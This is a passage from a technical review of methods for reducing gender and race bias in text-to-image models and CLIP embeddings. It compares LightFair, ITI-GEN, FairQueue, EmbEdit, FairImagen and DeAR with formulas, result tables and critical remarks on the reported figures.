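The image gap uses the same formula but replaces each prompt's vector with the average vector of the images generated from that prompt. It was the larger of the two gaps, and both shrank after the fix. The training objective is to close a third gap, which compares the vector for "CEO" with the average image vectors for male and female CEOs, because this gap tracks the gender imbalance in the generated images.

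To do this, LightFair generates pictures of each category, such as male and female CEOs, and averages their CLIP vectors to get a centre for each. It then trains a LoRA adapter on the text encoder to make "CEO" equally far from all the centres, again by minimising the standard deviation of the distances. Two further loss terms keep "CEO" near the overall centre of the images and make each category's prompt match its own images equally well.

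Backgrounds can interfere with the centres. A picture of a receptionist also contains a desk and a door, and these affect the average vector. LightFair therefore uses attention between the picture and its prompt to emphasise the person. In a test on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the three loss terms lowered gender bias from 0.70 to 0.45, and emphasising the person lowered it further to 0.34.

At generation, LightFair uses both versions of the encoder. The original encoder guides roughly the first quarter of the denoising process, and the corrected one guides the rest:

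- from step T (pure noise) to ¾T, the original encoder
- from ¾T to 0 (the finished image), the corrected encoder

The reasoning is that denoising sets the broad composition first and finer features, such as hair and facial features, later. In the sample images, gender was still almost impossible to tell at 0.7T. Switching earlier reduced bias just as well but sometimes added stray objects. Switching much later had almost no effect, because the person's features had already formed. FairFlow, by contrast, steers diffusion transformers during the early steps, so the best timing may depend on the model and the kind of correction.

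*LightFair* reports the following results for 100 images per prompt. Zero means equal shares.

| | Gender, original | Gender, LightFair | Race, original | Race, LightFair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.18 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.85 | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.40 |

These reductions are larger than those SANER or Fair Mapping achieved on occupations in their own tests, and *LightFair* reports a training burden about a quarter of that of earlier methods. *LightFair* proves that equal distances lead to equal shares under certain assumptions, so the remaining bias of 0.30 suggests that those assumptions hold only roughly, or that training doesn't make the distances fully equal. The effect was weaker on prompts that people had written freely, where gender bias on version 1.5 fell from 0.61 to 0.48. *LightFair* reports that the method also works on versions of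 Stable Diffusion with a diffusion transformer.

### Shifting the occupation word

Instead of correcting the vector for a whole prompt, Wu and colleagues change only the token for the occupation. They use a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that DiffLens applies to the U-Net's bottleneck. They trained it on the text encoder's vectors for about 257,000 short biographies, each labelled with one of 28 occupations and a gender. For each occupation, they average the autoencoder's features separately for men and women and take the difference Δ, which captures how texts about male nurses, for example, differ from texts about female nurses. When the model generates an image, the vector z for the occupation word becomes

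z′ = z + γ · DΔ

where D is the autoencoder's decoder, which turns features back into a vector, and γ is a small negative number. For an occupation outside the 28, the program uses a weighted average of the known directions, with more weight on the most similar ones.

This barely affects explicit prompts. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the share of them that produced the wrong gender fell from 0.84% to 0.06%. It also does little for neutral prompts, where the average share of the more common gender fell from 85.2% to 83.5%. That is a difference of about 14 images out of 830 (ten for each of 83 occupations), which could easily be chance. On SDXL the skew fell by more than 6%, but the Inception Score, a measure of image quality and variety, dropped from 13.8 to 10.3.

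The formula may explain part of the weak result. Since Δ always points from women to men and γ is negative, the shift moves every occupation towards women. That helps with plumbers but would increase the skew for nurses. A version that chose the sign of γ for each occupation might do better. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, Chuang and colleagues' matrix gave a lower share than the autoencoder, 76.6% against 82.5%, but it resulted in the wrong gender for 11% of prompts that specified gender.

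### Training on the finished faces

All these methods correct distances between vectors, on the assumption that this will also correct the images. Shen and colleagues instead generate images during training, classify the faces in them and adjust the model until the share of each group matches a chosen target.

The main difficulty is that a target distribution applies to a group of images, whereas training needs a target for each one. Shen and colleagues solve this by assigning categories to the faces in the way that requires the least overall change. For gender, the program generates 24 images from one prompt, and a classifier estimates the probability that each face is a woman's. The program then draws random sets of 24 labels from the target distribution, such as half women and half men. It matches each set to the faces with the least total change, so the faces that already look most like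 women receive the label "woman".

Because the draws are random, a set may contain 10 or 14 women instead of exactly 12. The program therefore averages over the draws and keeps a label only if the face receives it at least 80% of the time. With 24 faces and an even target, the ten that look most like women are assigned "woman", the ten that look most like men are assigned "man", and the four in between have no target. The loss is

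loss = (1/N) Σ [confidence ≥ 0.8] · cross-entropy(classifier's probabilities, assigned category)

where N is the number of images and the square bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If all 24 faces look male, ten of them still receive the label "woman", and training pushes the model to draw women from those seeds.

Other terms in the loss limit side effects. They keep each image similar to the one the original model generates from the same noise, with a looser requirement for faces that need to change category. They also keep each face similar to some real photograph of a face, because the model could otherwise get the intended classification by generating unnatural features.

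The signal from the finished image must then reach the text encoder through about 20 denoising steps. The exact gradient multiplies derivatives from many steps together, and the products become so large and erratic that training made no progress in 1,000 iterations of a simple test. Shen and colleagues leave the products out, treat the noisy latent at each step as fixed and weight all steps equally. This only approximates the gradient, but training with it works.

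Researchers trained a LoRA adapter on the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5 using 1,000 occupations, and tested it on 50 others with separately trained classifiers. Correcting for gender alone lowered the gender bias score from 0.67 to 0.23. Correcting for race alone lowered the race bias score from 0.42 to 0.12 but raised the gender score to 0.74. Correcting for both together lowered the gender score to 0.16 and the race score to 0.09. With 60 images per occupation, even a perfectly balanced model would score about 0.10 on gender by chance. The correction also worked, though less strongly, on 40 prompts from a web image collection, such as "A philosopher reading. Oil painting", where the gender score was 0.32, compared with 0.51 for UCE.

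The target can be an uneven split. In another test, Shen and colleagues aimed for 25% older people in every occupation while also balancing gender and race. The average was 24.8%, although individual occupations varied more. Balancing only gender and race had reduced the share of older people from 20.2% to 14.7%, so a fix can improve the attributes it targets while shifting others.

Because the same loss can train any part of the model, Shen and colleagues could compare the parts directly. The last two columns of the table show how similar the images are to those of the original model, measured with CLIP and with DINO, an image encoder trained without text. A value of 1 means identical vectors.

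| Part trained | Gender bias | Similarity (CLIP) | Similarity (DINO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.67 | – | – |
| Five learned vectors before the prompt | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Text encoder | 0.23 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| U-Net | 0.22 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Text encoder and U-Net | 0.17 | 0.80 | 0.74 |

Shen and colleagues concluded from the sample pictures that the U-Net is not the best single part to train, although by these numbers it reduces bias as much as the others and changes the images least. Training it sometimes spoiled skin texture, and it produced faces that the classifier labelled as one gender but that looked like the other to people. The U-Net controls fine detail, so it can learn to make small changes that alter the classifier's label but hardly affect how a person looks. A text encoder is less able to do this because it can only change the description that the backbone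 receives.

They therefore recommend training the text encoder or the prompt, and consider training the text encoder alone the best compromise between fairness and image quality. The argument is plausible, but they only show examples of the U-Net's failures and don't count them. Human labels for all five versions would show how much of the U-Net's apparent improvement is real. The text encoder also has a weakness. When Shen and colleagues trained it on occupations, sports and personal descriptions together, the model seemed to produce more faces that blended male and female features.

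## Can the prompt embedding be changed instead?

In Shen and colleagues' comparison, placing five learned vectors before the prompt reduced gender bias about as much as training the text encoder did. This kind of fix changes only the vectors for one prompt or one word, leaving the text encoder and the diffusion network unchanged. The vectors take up a few kilobytes, and leaving them out restores the original model.

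### Learning extra tokens from photographs

Adding a word such as "female" to a prompt also changes its embedding, but some categories are hard to put into words. Skin tone is an example, since people disagree about what "fair" or "medium" means. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *ITI-GEN*, use example pictures to define each category instead:

1. The developer collects reference images for an attribute, by default 25 per category.
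2. For each category, the program appends three new token vectors to the prompt, all zero at the start.
3. CLIP turns the reference images into vectors. The program averages them within each category and subtracts one average from the other, which gives a direction from, say, dark skin to light skin. It computes a second direction from the extended prompts in the same way.
4. Training adjusts the new tokens until the two directions are parallel.
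5. For each picture, the program draws a category at random and appends its tokens to the prompt.

For a pair of categories, the training loss is

loss = 1 − cos(Δ_image, Δ_prompt) + max(0, 0.8 − cos(extended prompt, original prompt))

where each Δ is one of the two directions and cos is the cosine similarity. Zhang and colleagues compare directions because tokens trained to match the reference images themselves would absorb everything in them, not just the attribute. The second term penalises an extended prompt only if its similarity to the original falls below 0.8. Without this term, FID rose from 60.4 to 77.8 when the reference images were celebrity photographs.

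To handle several attributes at once, the program adds their tokens together. Each attribute needs only its own reference set, so nobody has to find pictures for every combination. Training one attribute takes about five minutes on a single graphics card because training doesn't use the backbone.

The main test used Stable Diffusion 1.4, with 1,000 images per attribute. The score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from equal shares, which is 0.69 when all images fall into one of two categories. For glasses, tokens learned from photographs lowered the score from 0.375, roughly a 90/10 split, to 0.0002, while asking for glasses or no glasses in words left it at 0.371. For the 16 combinations of gender, age, glasses and smiling, the tokens lowered the score from 1.41 to 0.09, while words lowered it to 0.48. For gender alone, words worked practically as well as the tokens.

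### What the tokens absorb

Gallo Fernández, Matișan and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducibility Study of "ITI-GEN"*, repeated these experiments and confirmed most of the results, but found that the tokens can learn the wrong attribute. Most of the bald people in the reference photographs were men. With the tokens for baldness, every "bald" image showed a man and every "not bald" image showed a woman, and adding the tokens for "woman" did not produce bald women.

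To find the cause, they changed the reference set for glasses so that everyone with glasses was a man and everyone without them was a woman. The tokens then learned gender instead of glasses. When both categories contained only men, the tokens learned glasses correctly. The categories of a reference set therefore have to differ only in the intended attribute, which is harder to ensure than collecting 25 pictures of each.

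Combining attributes worked less well than Zhang and colleagues had reported. The score for the same 16 combinations was 0.36 instead of 0.09, and training time grew exponentially with the number of attributes. Written prompts did better than learned tokens once Gallo Fernández and colleagues changed how they expressed "without". Asking for a person "without glasses" makes glasses more likely, so they replaced the empty prompt in the guidance formula with "eyeglasses", which pushes the picture away from glasses. This method scored 0.0003 on the 16 combinations, and people preferred its pictures to ITI-GEN's in 57% of comparisons. It doesn't help with skin tone, where learned tokens remain useful.

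Tokens trained with "a headshot of a person" also work with other prompts, but the pictures get worse. FID was 55 for headshots of a person, 153 for firefighters and 158 for doctors. Part of this gap may arise because FID compared the pictures with ordinary portraits rather than photographs of people in work clothes.

In *FairQueue*, Teo, Abdollahzadeh and colleagues (2024) traced the loss of quality to the training objective. They studied attributes that words describe well, such as smiling, so that the difference between "a person smiling" and "a person not smiling" could serve as the correct direction. The direction between the two groups of reference photographs differed considerably from this one, probably because the groups also differed in things like pose and accessories. The learned tokens matched the photographs' direction almost perfectly, so they presumably picked up these differences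 too. Some of the resulting pictures showed several distorted faces, a vague cartoon or a dog.

Cross-attention maps showed that, during generation, the learned tokens wrongly acted on the background or on scattered spots, and words such as "of" and "a" became unusually active. To find out when the damage occurred, Teo and colleagues switched prompts partway through denoising. Starting with the learned tokens and changing to plain words still produced a malformed picture. The reverse order produced a picture that had a sound structure and still showed the intended attribute.

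FairQueue therefore uses the prompt without any added tokens in the early steps and adds the learned tokens later. Adding them late weakens the attribute, so FairQueue also amplifies the attention that the learned tokens receive. Teo and colleagues report that it produces better pictures than ITI-GEN, with competitive fairness. *LightFair* similarly uses the original encoder first and the corrected one afterwards.

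A later comparison on Stable Diffusion 3, in *FairImagen* (Fu, Brown and colleagues, 2025), was less favourable. Its gender score is 0 when every image shows the same gender and 1 at parity. The original model scored 0.17, ITI-GEN 0.27 and FairQueue 0.20. FairQueue had better image quality than ITI-GEN (0.62 compared with 0.53) but lost most of ITI-GEN's small gain in fairness. Both methods were developed on an older model with a U-Net, so the poor results may partly reflect how Fu and colleagues adapted them.

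### Changing a single word

A text encoder begins by looking up each token's stored vector in a table. *Minimal, Local, and Robust* (He, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) presents EmbEdit, which changes only the stored vector for one word, such as "nurse". This means changing 768 numbers in Stable Diffusion 1.4. SDXL and FLUX each have two text encoders, so the totals are 2,048 and 4,864.

Training compares the encoder's output for the occupation with its output for each category. If h is the output for "nurse" and h_g the output for category g, the program adjusts the stored vector to minimise

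Σ_g ‖h − h_g‖²

With two equally weighted categories, the minimum is halfway between them. With three or more, it is at their average, which may not be equally far from each.

He and colleagues tested EmbEdit on six occupations with 144 images each, using CLIP as the classifier. The share of women rose from 6% to 40% among CEOs and from 3% to 56% among farmers, and fell from 97% to 44% among housekeepers. EmbEdit scored 0.12 on the measure used for TIME and UCE, where zero is parity, compared with 0.31 for TIME and 0.39 for UCE. Even a balanced model would score about 0.07 by chance. He and colleagues report a score of 0.60 for the original model, but the shares they list for the six occupations give an average score of 0.72, so the improvement is larger than they state.

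The main advantage over TIME and UCE is that the edit can't affect a prompt that doesn't contain the edited word, so the same seed gives exactly the same picture as before. Phrases of several words are a problem, however. After an edit that made "ice cream" strawberry-flavoured, "a bucket of ice" also took on a red colour.

Editing a token affects other prompts that contain it often enough to matter. In a test with 104 edits to objects on Stable Diffusion 1.4, the share of correct images for neighbouring prompts fell from 89% to 77%. Prompts without an edited token can't have changed, so the drop must come from prompts that contain one. An edit to "police officer" could likewise affect "army officer", since both contain "officer".

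One edit takes about 0.4 seconds, and dozens of edits in a row did not noticeably degrade the images. For race, He and colleagues show sample images but report no measurements, because they consider classifying race by appearance too ambiguous.

### Shifting the end of the prompt

In *Unlocking Intrinsic Fairness in Stable Diffusion*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024) argue that a model can already produce a more balanced mix of people, but the prompt pushes it too strongly towards the majority. As evidence, they generated pictures of the less common gender in an occupation, such as female doctors, added noise to them, and had Stable Diffusion 1.5 denoise them with the neutral prompt "doctor". More of the resulting pictures showed women than when the model started from random noise alone.

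Kim and colleagues conclude that suitable starting noise exists but is rarely sampled. A simpler explanation is that the noisy pictures still contained traces of the woman in the originals.

Their other experiments don't depend on this interpretation. Lowering the guidance scale reduced the majority's share, and so did adding random noise to the text vectors. Both also made the pictures match their prompts less well, so Kim and colleagues looked for a more targeted change. They take the encoder's vectors for "female", subtract those for an empty prompt, and add the difference to the user's prompt:

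c′ = c + m · [f("female") − f("")]

Here f is the text encoder and c is the original embedding. The mask m is 0 for the words of the prompt and 1 from the end marker onwards, including the padding. For each image, the program picks "female" or "male" at random and alternates between c and c′ from one denoising step to the next. This method needs no training or extra computation in the backbone.

The mask helps the model follow explicit requests. When Kim and colleagues added the "female" difference at every position, prompts for a man produced mostly women. When they added it only from the end marker onwards, the same prompts still produced mostly men. In their comparison, Fair Diffusion produced almost equal shares of men and women even when the prompt asked for a man.

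The table shows the share of the less common gender in 1,000 images that Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated for each occupation. The training data column gives an earlier estimate from the collection used to train the model.

| | Training data | Original model | With shifted embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women among CEOs | 15% | 3% | 34% |
| Women among doctors | 41% | 8% | 37% |
| Women among pilots | 30% | 15% | 39% |
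| Women among technicians | 31% | 1% | 16% |
| Men among fashion designers | 24% | 8% | 46% |
| Men among librarians | 26% | 19% | 41% |
| Men among teachers | 37% | 22% | 47% |
| Men among nurses | 11% | 1% | 3% |

The average distance from 50% fell from 40 to 17 percentage points, about the same as with Fair Diffusion. Kim and colleagues attribute the failure for nurses to severe bias in the training data. The table only weakly supports this, because CEOs had a similar imbalance in the data and improved far more, while technicians had a milder one and improved little.

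The method hardly affects other scenes. On 5,000 everyday captions, CLIPScore stayed at 26.6 and FID rose from 25.2 to 25.6. Fair Diffusion sometimes added body parts to pictures of furniture, such as a head on a desk, but the shifted embedding did not.

### Removing group information and adding some back

FairImagen, the method that Fu and colleagues propose, is related to the projection that Chuang and colleagues apply to the encoder's output, but it also tries to preserve the rest of the prompt's meaning. It starts from a small set of prompts that name a group, such as "a lady playing computer". Principal component analysis finds the directions in which the vectors for these prompts vary most. FairImagen uses a fair version, which looks for a matrix P with perpendicular columns of length one that minimises

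−Tr(PᵀΣP) + λ‖BP‖²

Σ is the covariance matrix of the prompt vectors, and B has one row for each group, computed from that group's vectors. The first term favours directions that distinguish prompts, and the second penalises directions that reveal the group. Multiplying an embedding by PPᵀ keeps only the chosen directions.

With this step alone, people can look too neutral, such as a man with feminine features. FairImagen therefore adds some group information back to the pooled vector, which represents the prompt as a whole:

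e″ = e′ + ε · δ · v_g

Here v_g points from the average of all training prompts to the average for group g. The program draws δ at random from values typical of that group, and ε sets the overall strength.

Fu and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 3 on 100 occupations, with 12 images for each. Correcting gender alone raised the gender score from 0.17 to 0.56, and correcting race alone raised the race score, which uses the same scale, from 0.19 to 0.39. Correcting both together gave 0.54 for gender and 0.32 for race. The gender correction reduced prompt-matching slightly, from 0.79 to 0.77, and image quality from 0.57 to 0.54.

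A gender score of 0.56 corresponds to a 72/28 split. The true balance is probably better, because with only 12 images, even a perfectly balanced model would score about 0.77 on average due to chance.

Naming the group in the prompt worked better still, scoring 0.73 for gender. Fu and colleagues treat this as an upper bound because somebody has to write the prompts by hand. That is a weak objection for simple prompts, since Sakurai and Sato's method adds the category automatically. The 0.73 is surprisingly low, since the prompts specified women and men equally often. Either the model generated the wrong gender for some prompts, or DeepFace mislabelled some faces, in which case FairImagen's score is also too low.

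FairImagen affects the scene more when it corrects several attributes at once. In the sample pictures of CEOs, correcting gender or race alone left them coherent, but correcting both also changed the background and style. Keeping fewer directions in P, or adding more noise, made the groups more equal but produced lower-quality images that matched the prompt less closely.

Fu and colleagues also tried prompts where history largely determines the gender, such as "the Pope" and "a middle ages blacksmith". Naming groups in the prompt produced female blacksmiths, whereas FairImagen still produced mostly men. They interpret this as preserving the prompt's meaning. But the method does not distinguish historical facts from strong stereotypes, so it could also leave a heavily skewed modern occupation uncorrected.

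### Adding vectors in newer models

Sambandham and Schön (2026), in *Embedding Arithmetic*, tested simple addition on two diffusion transformers, FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. They encode a prompt for an occupation with and without an attribute word, subtract one vector from the other, and average the differences over ten occupations. After scaling the result to length one, they add it to the embedding of a new prompt:

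e_new = e + α · v

The user sets the strength α. On FLUX, the method changes only the pooled CLIP vector, not the T5 token vectors.

Sambandham and Schön also used these vectors to study how the encoder represents groups. The vectors for "male" and "female" were positively correlated, probably because both also carry a general signal that the picture shows a person. The vectors for different races were correlated too. If the encoder stored each attribute separately, the vectors for different attributes would be perpendicular, and "male" and "female" might point in opposite directions. They call the space entangled, which means a push towards one category can also change others.

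Adding vectors still works fairly well within limits. The sum of the vectors for "black" and "female" was close to the vector for "black female", with a cosine similarity above 0.87, and for most groups the summed and single vectors produced nearly the same mix of people. As α increased, the carpenters in the pictures changed from men to women at about 0.75, while the nurses changed from women to men only at about 1.5. Above 3, the occupation began to disappear from the pictures.

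To measure this loss, Sambandham and Schön introduce the Concept Coherence Score, which is the average probability that three visual question-answering models give to "yes" when asked "Is the person in this image a nurse?" This avoids using CLIP to judge a change made in CLIP's own space. However, the three models may have their own stereotypes, and the question covers only the occupation. The claim that the method preserves the background and layout rests on sample pictures.

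The table shows results for FLUX.1-dev with 100 images per occupation and α = 1.25. Sambandham and Schön call all four occupations unseen, but mechanics are among the ten occupations they used to make the vectors, so only the other three test whether the vectors work for new occupations. Entropy measures balance, from 0 when all images fall in one category to 1 when the categories are equally common. It changes little near an even split, so a 56/44 split still scores 0.99.

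| | Firefighter | Mechanic | Flight attendant | Nurse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender balance: original | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.41 | 0.00 |
| Gender balance: gender vectors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Gender balance: gender-and-race vectors | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| Race balance: original | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Race balance: gender vectors | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Race balance: gender-and-race vectors | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
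| Coherence: original | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Coherence: gender-and-race vectors | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.57 |

Vectors that combine gender and race improved both with almost no loss of coherence. The weakest result is for nurses, where 0.68 corresponds to a split of about 82/18. A strength of 1.25 is lower than the strength at which nurses changed gender in the earlier test, so choosing a strength for each occupation would probably work better. Results on Stable Diffusion 3.5 were similar, but flight attendants remained at about 88/12.

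Because the pooled vector describes the whole picture, the method can't give two people in one scene different genders. A prompt for "a team of doctors" could produce doctors who all belong to the same group.

### Adjusting the embedding while the picture forms

All these methods set the change to the embedding before the picture starts to form. Text Embedding Steering (Kim and colleagues, 2026) checks the picture as it forms and corrects the embedding along the way.

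It first generates a rough preview from each seed. CLIP ranks the previews by how male or female the person looks, and the program assigns "male" to one half and "female" to the other. Most seeds that already give the right gender can therefore keep it. After a small initial correction, the main work takes place between 10% and 50% of the way through denoising. At each of these steps, the program:

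1. estimates the finished picture by removing all the noise that the backbone predicts
2. uses CLIP to compare this estimate with "a male person", "a female person" and the original prompt
3. adjusts the embedding to bring the picture closer to the assigned gender while keeping it close to the prompt
4. uses the new embedding for the next denoising step.

The loss also penalises large changes to the embedding. During the first 10% of denoising, the estimated picture is too noisy for CLIP to evaluate. Corrections made late in denoising mostly affect small details.

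Kim and colleagues tested six occupations with 100 images each, repeated five times, and labelled the faces with FairFace. On the bias measure from *LightFair*, where zero means equal shares, Stable Diffusion 2.1's score fell from 0.85 to 0.26 for gender and from 0.63 to 0.15 for race. On version 1.5, the gender score fell from 0.73 to 0.09. They list 0.30 for LightFair and 0.39 for ITI-GEN on that version, but their LightFair figures match those in the *LightFair* paper, so they may have copied the competing results instead of rerunning the methods.

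The repeated corrections account for nearly all of the improvement. In a separate test on gender, the initial correction alone lowered the score only from 0.82 to 0.81, while the repeated corrections alone lowered it to 0.29 and both together to 0.25. Without the term that keeps the picture close to the prompt, the prompt-matching score fell from 30.1 to 28.7.

After the gender correction, the pictures were about as similar to the originals as LightFair's were, with a CLIP similarity of 0.76 compared with 0.75 for LightFair. After the race correction, they were less similar to the originals than LightFair's, at 0.70 compared with 0.77.

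With a different prompt wording, the bias score was still low, at 0.19 for gender, but FID rose from 275 to 304. It is unclear whether the new wording made the pictures worse, because the comparison may mix two models. Kim and colleagues label this test as version 2.1, yet every figure they give for the original model matches their table for version 1.5.

The method also takes 37 seconds per picture instead of 3 on a high-end consumer graphics card, and needs almost three times as much memory.

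## What do additive image residuals do?

CLIP also has an image encoder, which turns a picture into a vector. *DeAR* (Seth, Hemani and Agarwal, 2023) corrects this vector by adding a learned vector to it, called the additive residual. The method is meant to make image search and image recognition fairer. An ordinary Stable Diffusion model generates pictures from text vectors and doesn't use CLIP's image vector, so DeAR as published can't change its pictures.

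### Training the residual

Let x be CLIP's vector for a photograph. DeAR replaces it with

x′ = x + r(x)

where r is a linear layer. CLIP's own weights stay as they are. Training has two stages:

1. A small classifier learns to read race, age and gender from x. It has seven outputs for race, four for age and two for gender, to match the labels of the 86,700 FairFace training photographs, so a new category would require a new classifier.
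2. The residual layer then learns to change x so that this classifier fails.

The loss for the second stage has three parts:

loss = w₁ · ‖x − x′‖² + w₂ · Σₐ max(softmax(ŷₐ)) − Σₐ wₐ · cross-entropy(yₐ, ŷₐ)

The sums run over race, age and gender. For each attribute a, yₐ is the true label, ŷₐ is the classifier's output for x′, and the w's are weights that the developer chooses.

The first part keeps the new vector close to the original, so that CLIP can still tell a dog from a car. The third part rewards wrong answers from the classifier. On its own, it could take the classifier from 95% sure that a photograph shows a woman to 95% sure that it shows a man, which reveals the gender just as clearly. The second part prevents this by penalising the classifier's highest probability, which is lowest when every category has the same probability, 50% for each gender and about 14% for each race.

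One residual handles all three attributes. Seth and colleagues also trained a separate residual for each attribute and applied them one after another. This reduced bias reasonably well, but accuracy on ImageNet, a standard object recognition test, fell to 44.43%, compared with 55.84% for the single joint residual.

### Effects on search and recognition

The main test is an image search scored with MaxSkew, like the one used for SANER. Seth and colleagues compare each category's share of the top k matches with its share of the whole collection, rather than with an equal share, and they don't multiply the score by 100.

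The captions are either flattering, such as "photo of a smart engineer", or insulting. Seth and colleagues used FairFace, which contains cropped faces, and PATA, their own collection of 4,934 web photographs of people in 24 kinds of scene. The table gives the average MaxSkew for CLIP, with k = 1,000 for FairFace and k = 100 for PATA.

| Attribute and captions | FairFace: CLIP | FairFace: with DeAR | PATA: CLIP | PATA: with DeAR |
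|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age, positive | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Age, negative | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Race, positive | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Race, negative | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Gender, positive | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Gender, negative | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.22 |

For a single caption and a collection with equal numbers of men and women, a drop from 0.36 to 0.14 would mean that the more common gender's share fell from 72% to 58%. The average reduction across the six rows is 46% on FairFace but only 16% on PATA. The residual was trained on FairFace's cropped faces, so it probably transfers only partly to photographs of whole scenes.

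The correction can also overshoot. On FLAVA, another model that matches images and text, it raised a related skew score for race and positive captions from 0.31 to 0.37 and changed the favoured group from Middle Eastern to East Asian people. Seth and colleagues suggest lowering the weight for race in such cases.

Adding the residual slightly reduces accuracy. For the CLIP version ViT-B/32, accuracy fell from 58.08% to 55.84% on ImageNet and from 62.93% to 60.08% on CIFAR-100. It fell more on a test of facial expressions, from 43.83% to 39.60%, perhaps because the residual alters the information about faces in the vector.

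In *A Unified Debiasing Approach for Vision-Language Models across Modalities and Tasks*, Jung, Jang and Wang (2024) tested DeAR on other photographs and found a similar pattern. They used the same version of CLIP and measured how well it recognised the occupations of men and women. Across 52 occupations, the average gap between men and women fell from 11.6 to 10.4 percentage points, and overall accuracy fell from 52.2% to 50.1%.

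### Does the attribute disappear?

DeAR trains the residual to fool one particular classifier, so a new classifier trained on the corrected vectors may still be able to predict the attributes. Jung and colleagues report that a gender classifier was about as accurate after DeAR as before. They attribute this to the adversarial training, whose learning rate, weight decay and loss weights are hard to tune.

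Better settings might not solve the problem, because the residual is linear. If r(x) = Ax + b, then x′ = (I + A)x + b, and anyone can recover x from x′ unless training shrinks some direction to exactly zero. For example, if one coordinate is +1 for women and −1 for men, DeAR might shrink it to +0.1 and −0.1. Gender would then have little influence on which photographs match a caption, so the skew would fall. But a new classifier could still recover gender by multiplying the coordinate by ten, so DeAR can make search results fairer without removing the information.

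Jung and colleagues' own method, SFID, overwrites part of the vector instead:

1. A random forest, which is a large set of decision trees that vote, learns to predict gender from the vectors.
2. The program selects the 50 coordinates that contribute most to the prediction.
3. It finds the examples whose gender the forest is least sure about and averages their values on those coordinates.
4. It writes these averages into every new vector and leaves the other coordinates alone.

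Training the forest takes about a minute. Since the selected coordinates are now the same for everyone, they carry no information about gender.

After SFID overwrites some coordinates of a CLIP vector, the remaining coordinates still reveal gender and race. In *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) applied SFID to CLIP vectors of FairFace photographs, overwrote 100 of the 512 coordinates and trained new linear classifiers on the result. Accuracy for gender fell only from 94.7% to 94.0%, where guessing would give 50%. For race it fell from 71.4% to 70.9%. Overwriting coordinates to remove gender could also alter information about race, since 37 of the 100 most important coordinates for gender were among the top 100 for race.

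Zhao and colleagues' alternative, SPD, removes directions instead of coordinates. It trains a linear classifier, removes the direction the classifier relies on, and repeats this with a new classifier. It then adds back an average value along the removed directions. Removing one direction still left the accuracy for gender at 92.9%, but removing five lowered it to 67.7% and left the accuracy for race and age almost unchanged.

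### Which image generators use such a vector?

In image search, the image's vector and the caption's vector both affect the result. Lian, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees*, tested corrections to each. Gender skew in their search test was 20.3 for the original CLIP, 13.4 after correcting the image vectors, 13.3 after correcting the text vectors and 11.8 after correcting both. For image generation, they correct only the text vectors, because Stable Diffusion uses CLIP's text encoder but not its image encoder.

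*Training-Free Bias Mitigation by LLM-Assisted Bias Detection and Latent Variable Guidance* (Sakurai and Sato, 2025) cites DeAR's "additive residual image vectors" as a way to make text-to-image models fair. The experiments in *DeAR* don't support this, because they cover search, classification and object detection but not image generation. The general idea does carry over to text, where Hirota and colleagues use a learned residual in SANER.

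Some generators do produce a CLIP image vector as an intermediate step. OpenAI's DALL·E 2 (2022) first turns the prompt into a CLIP image vector and then generates a picture from that vector. Kandinsky 2 and the Stable Diffusion variant Stable unCLIP can work the same way. A developer could insert DeAR's residual between the two stages, but no one appears to have published a test of this.

DeAR might also fail to balance the pictures. It makes every vector ambiguous, and, as with Chuang and colleagues' neutral text vectors, the next stage's own bias might still determine the gender shown. A residual meant to balance the pictures would need a different training goal, such as changing a chosen share of the vectors from "male" to "female".

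DeAR may be more useful for choosing among finished pictures. Some systems generate several candidates and keep the one with the highest CLIPScore, which does depend on the image vector. *Bias Begets Bias* (2024) reports that CLIPScore's bias gives a model that draws only male doctors and only female nurses a score over 5% higher than a balanced model. DeAR was designed for matching tasks like this one, but its effect on the choice of picture is also untested.

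### The text-to-image experiments

Jung and colleagues ran DeAR on two image generators, SDXL and CoDi, which converts between text, images, audio and video. But they seem to have moved the residual to a different part of the system. Their slides show only a text encoder and an image decoder for this task, so the experiment tests DeAR's training method rather than a correction to CLIP's image vector.

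The other baselines were CLIP-clip, Prompt-Debias and the unmodified models. CLIP-clip sets the 60 coordinates most closely related to gender to zero. Prompt-Debias is the projection method from Chuang and colleagues. Each prompt named one of 83 occupations and asked for a man, a woman or "a person", with ten images per prompt. BLIP-2, a vision-language model, labelled the gender of the person in each image.

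Zhao and colleagues later tested SPD with the same set-up. Their figures for DeAR match those of Jung and colleagues exactly, so they don't count as a second test. In the table, "wrong gender" is the share of images that didn't show the gender in the prompt. "Majority share" is the average share of the more common gender when the prompt was for "a person".

| | SDXL: wrong gender | SDXL: majority share | CoDi: wrong gender | CoDi: majority share |
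|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.4% | 83.3% | 5.5% | 84.9% |
| DeAR | 44.6% | 99.9% | 5.4% | 86.1% |
| CLIP-clip | 2.1% | 82.1% | 5.0% | 84.6% |
| Prompt-Debias | 42.5% | 82.8% | 42.0% | 81.6% |
| SFID | 0.8% | 81.6% | 2.6% | 82.8% |
| SPD | 0.8% | 78.7% | 2.5% | 81.2% |

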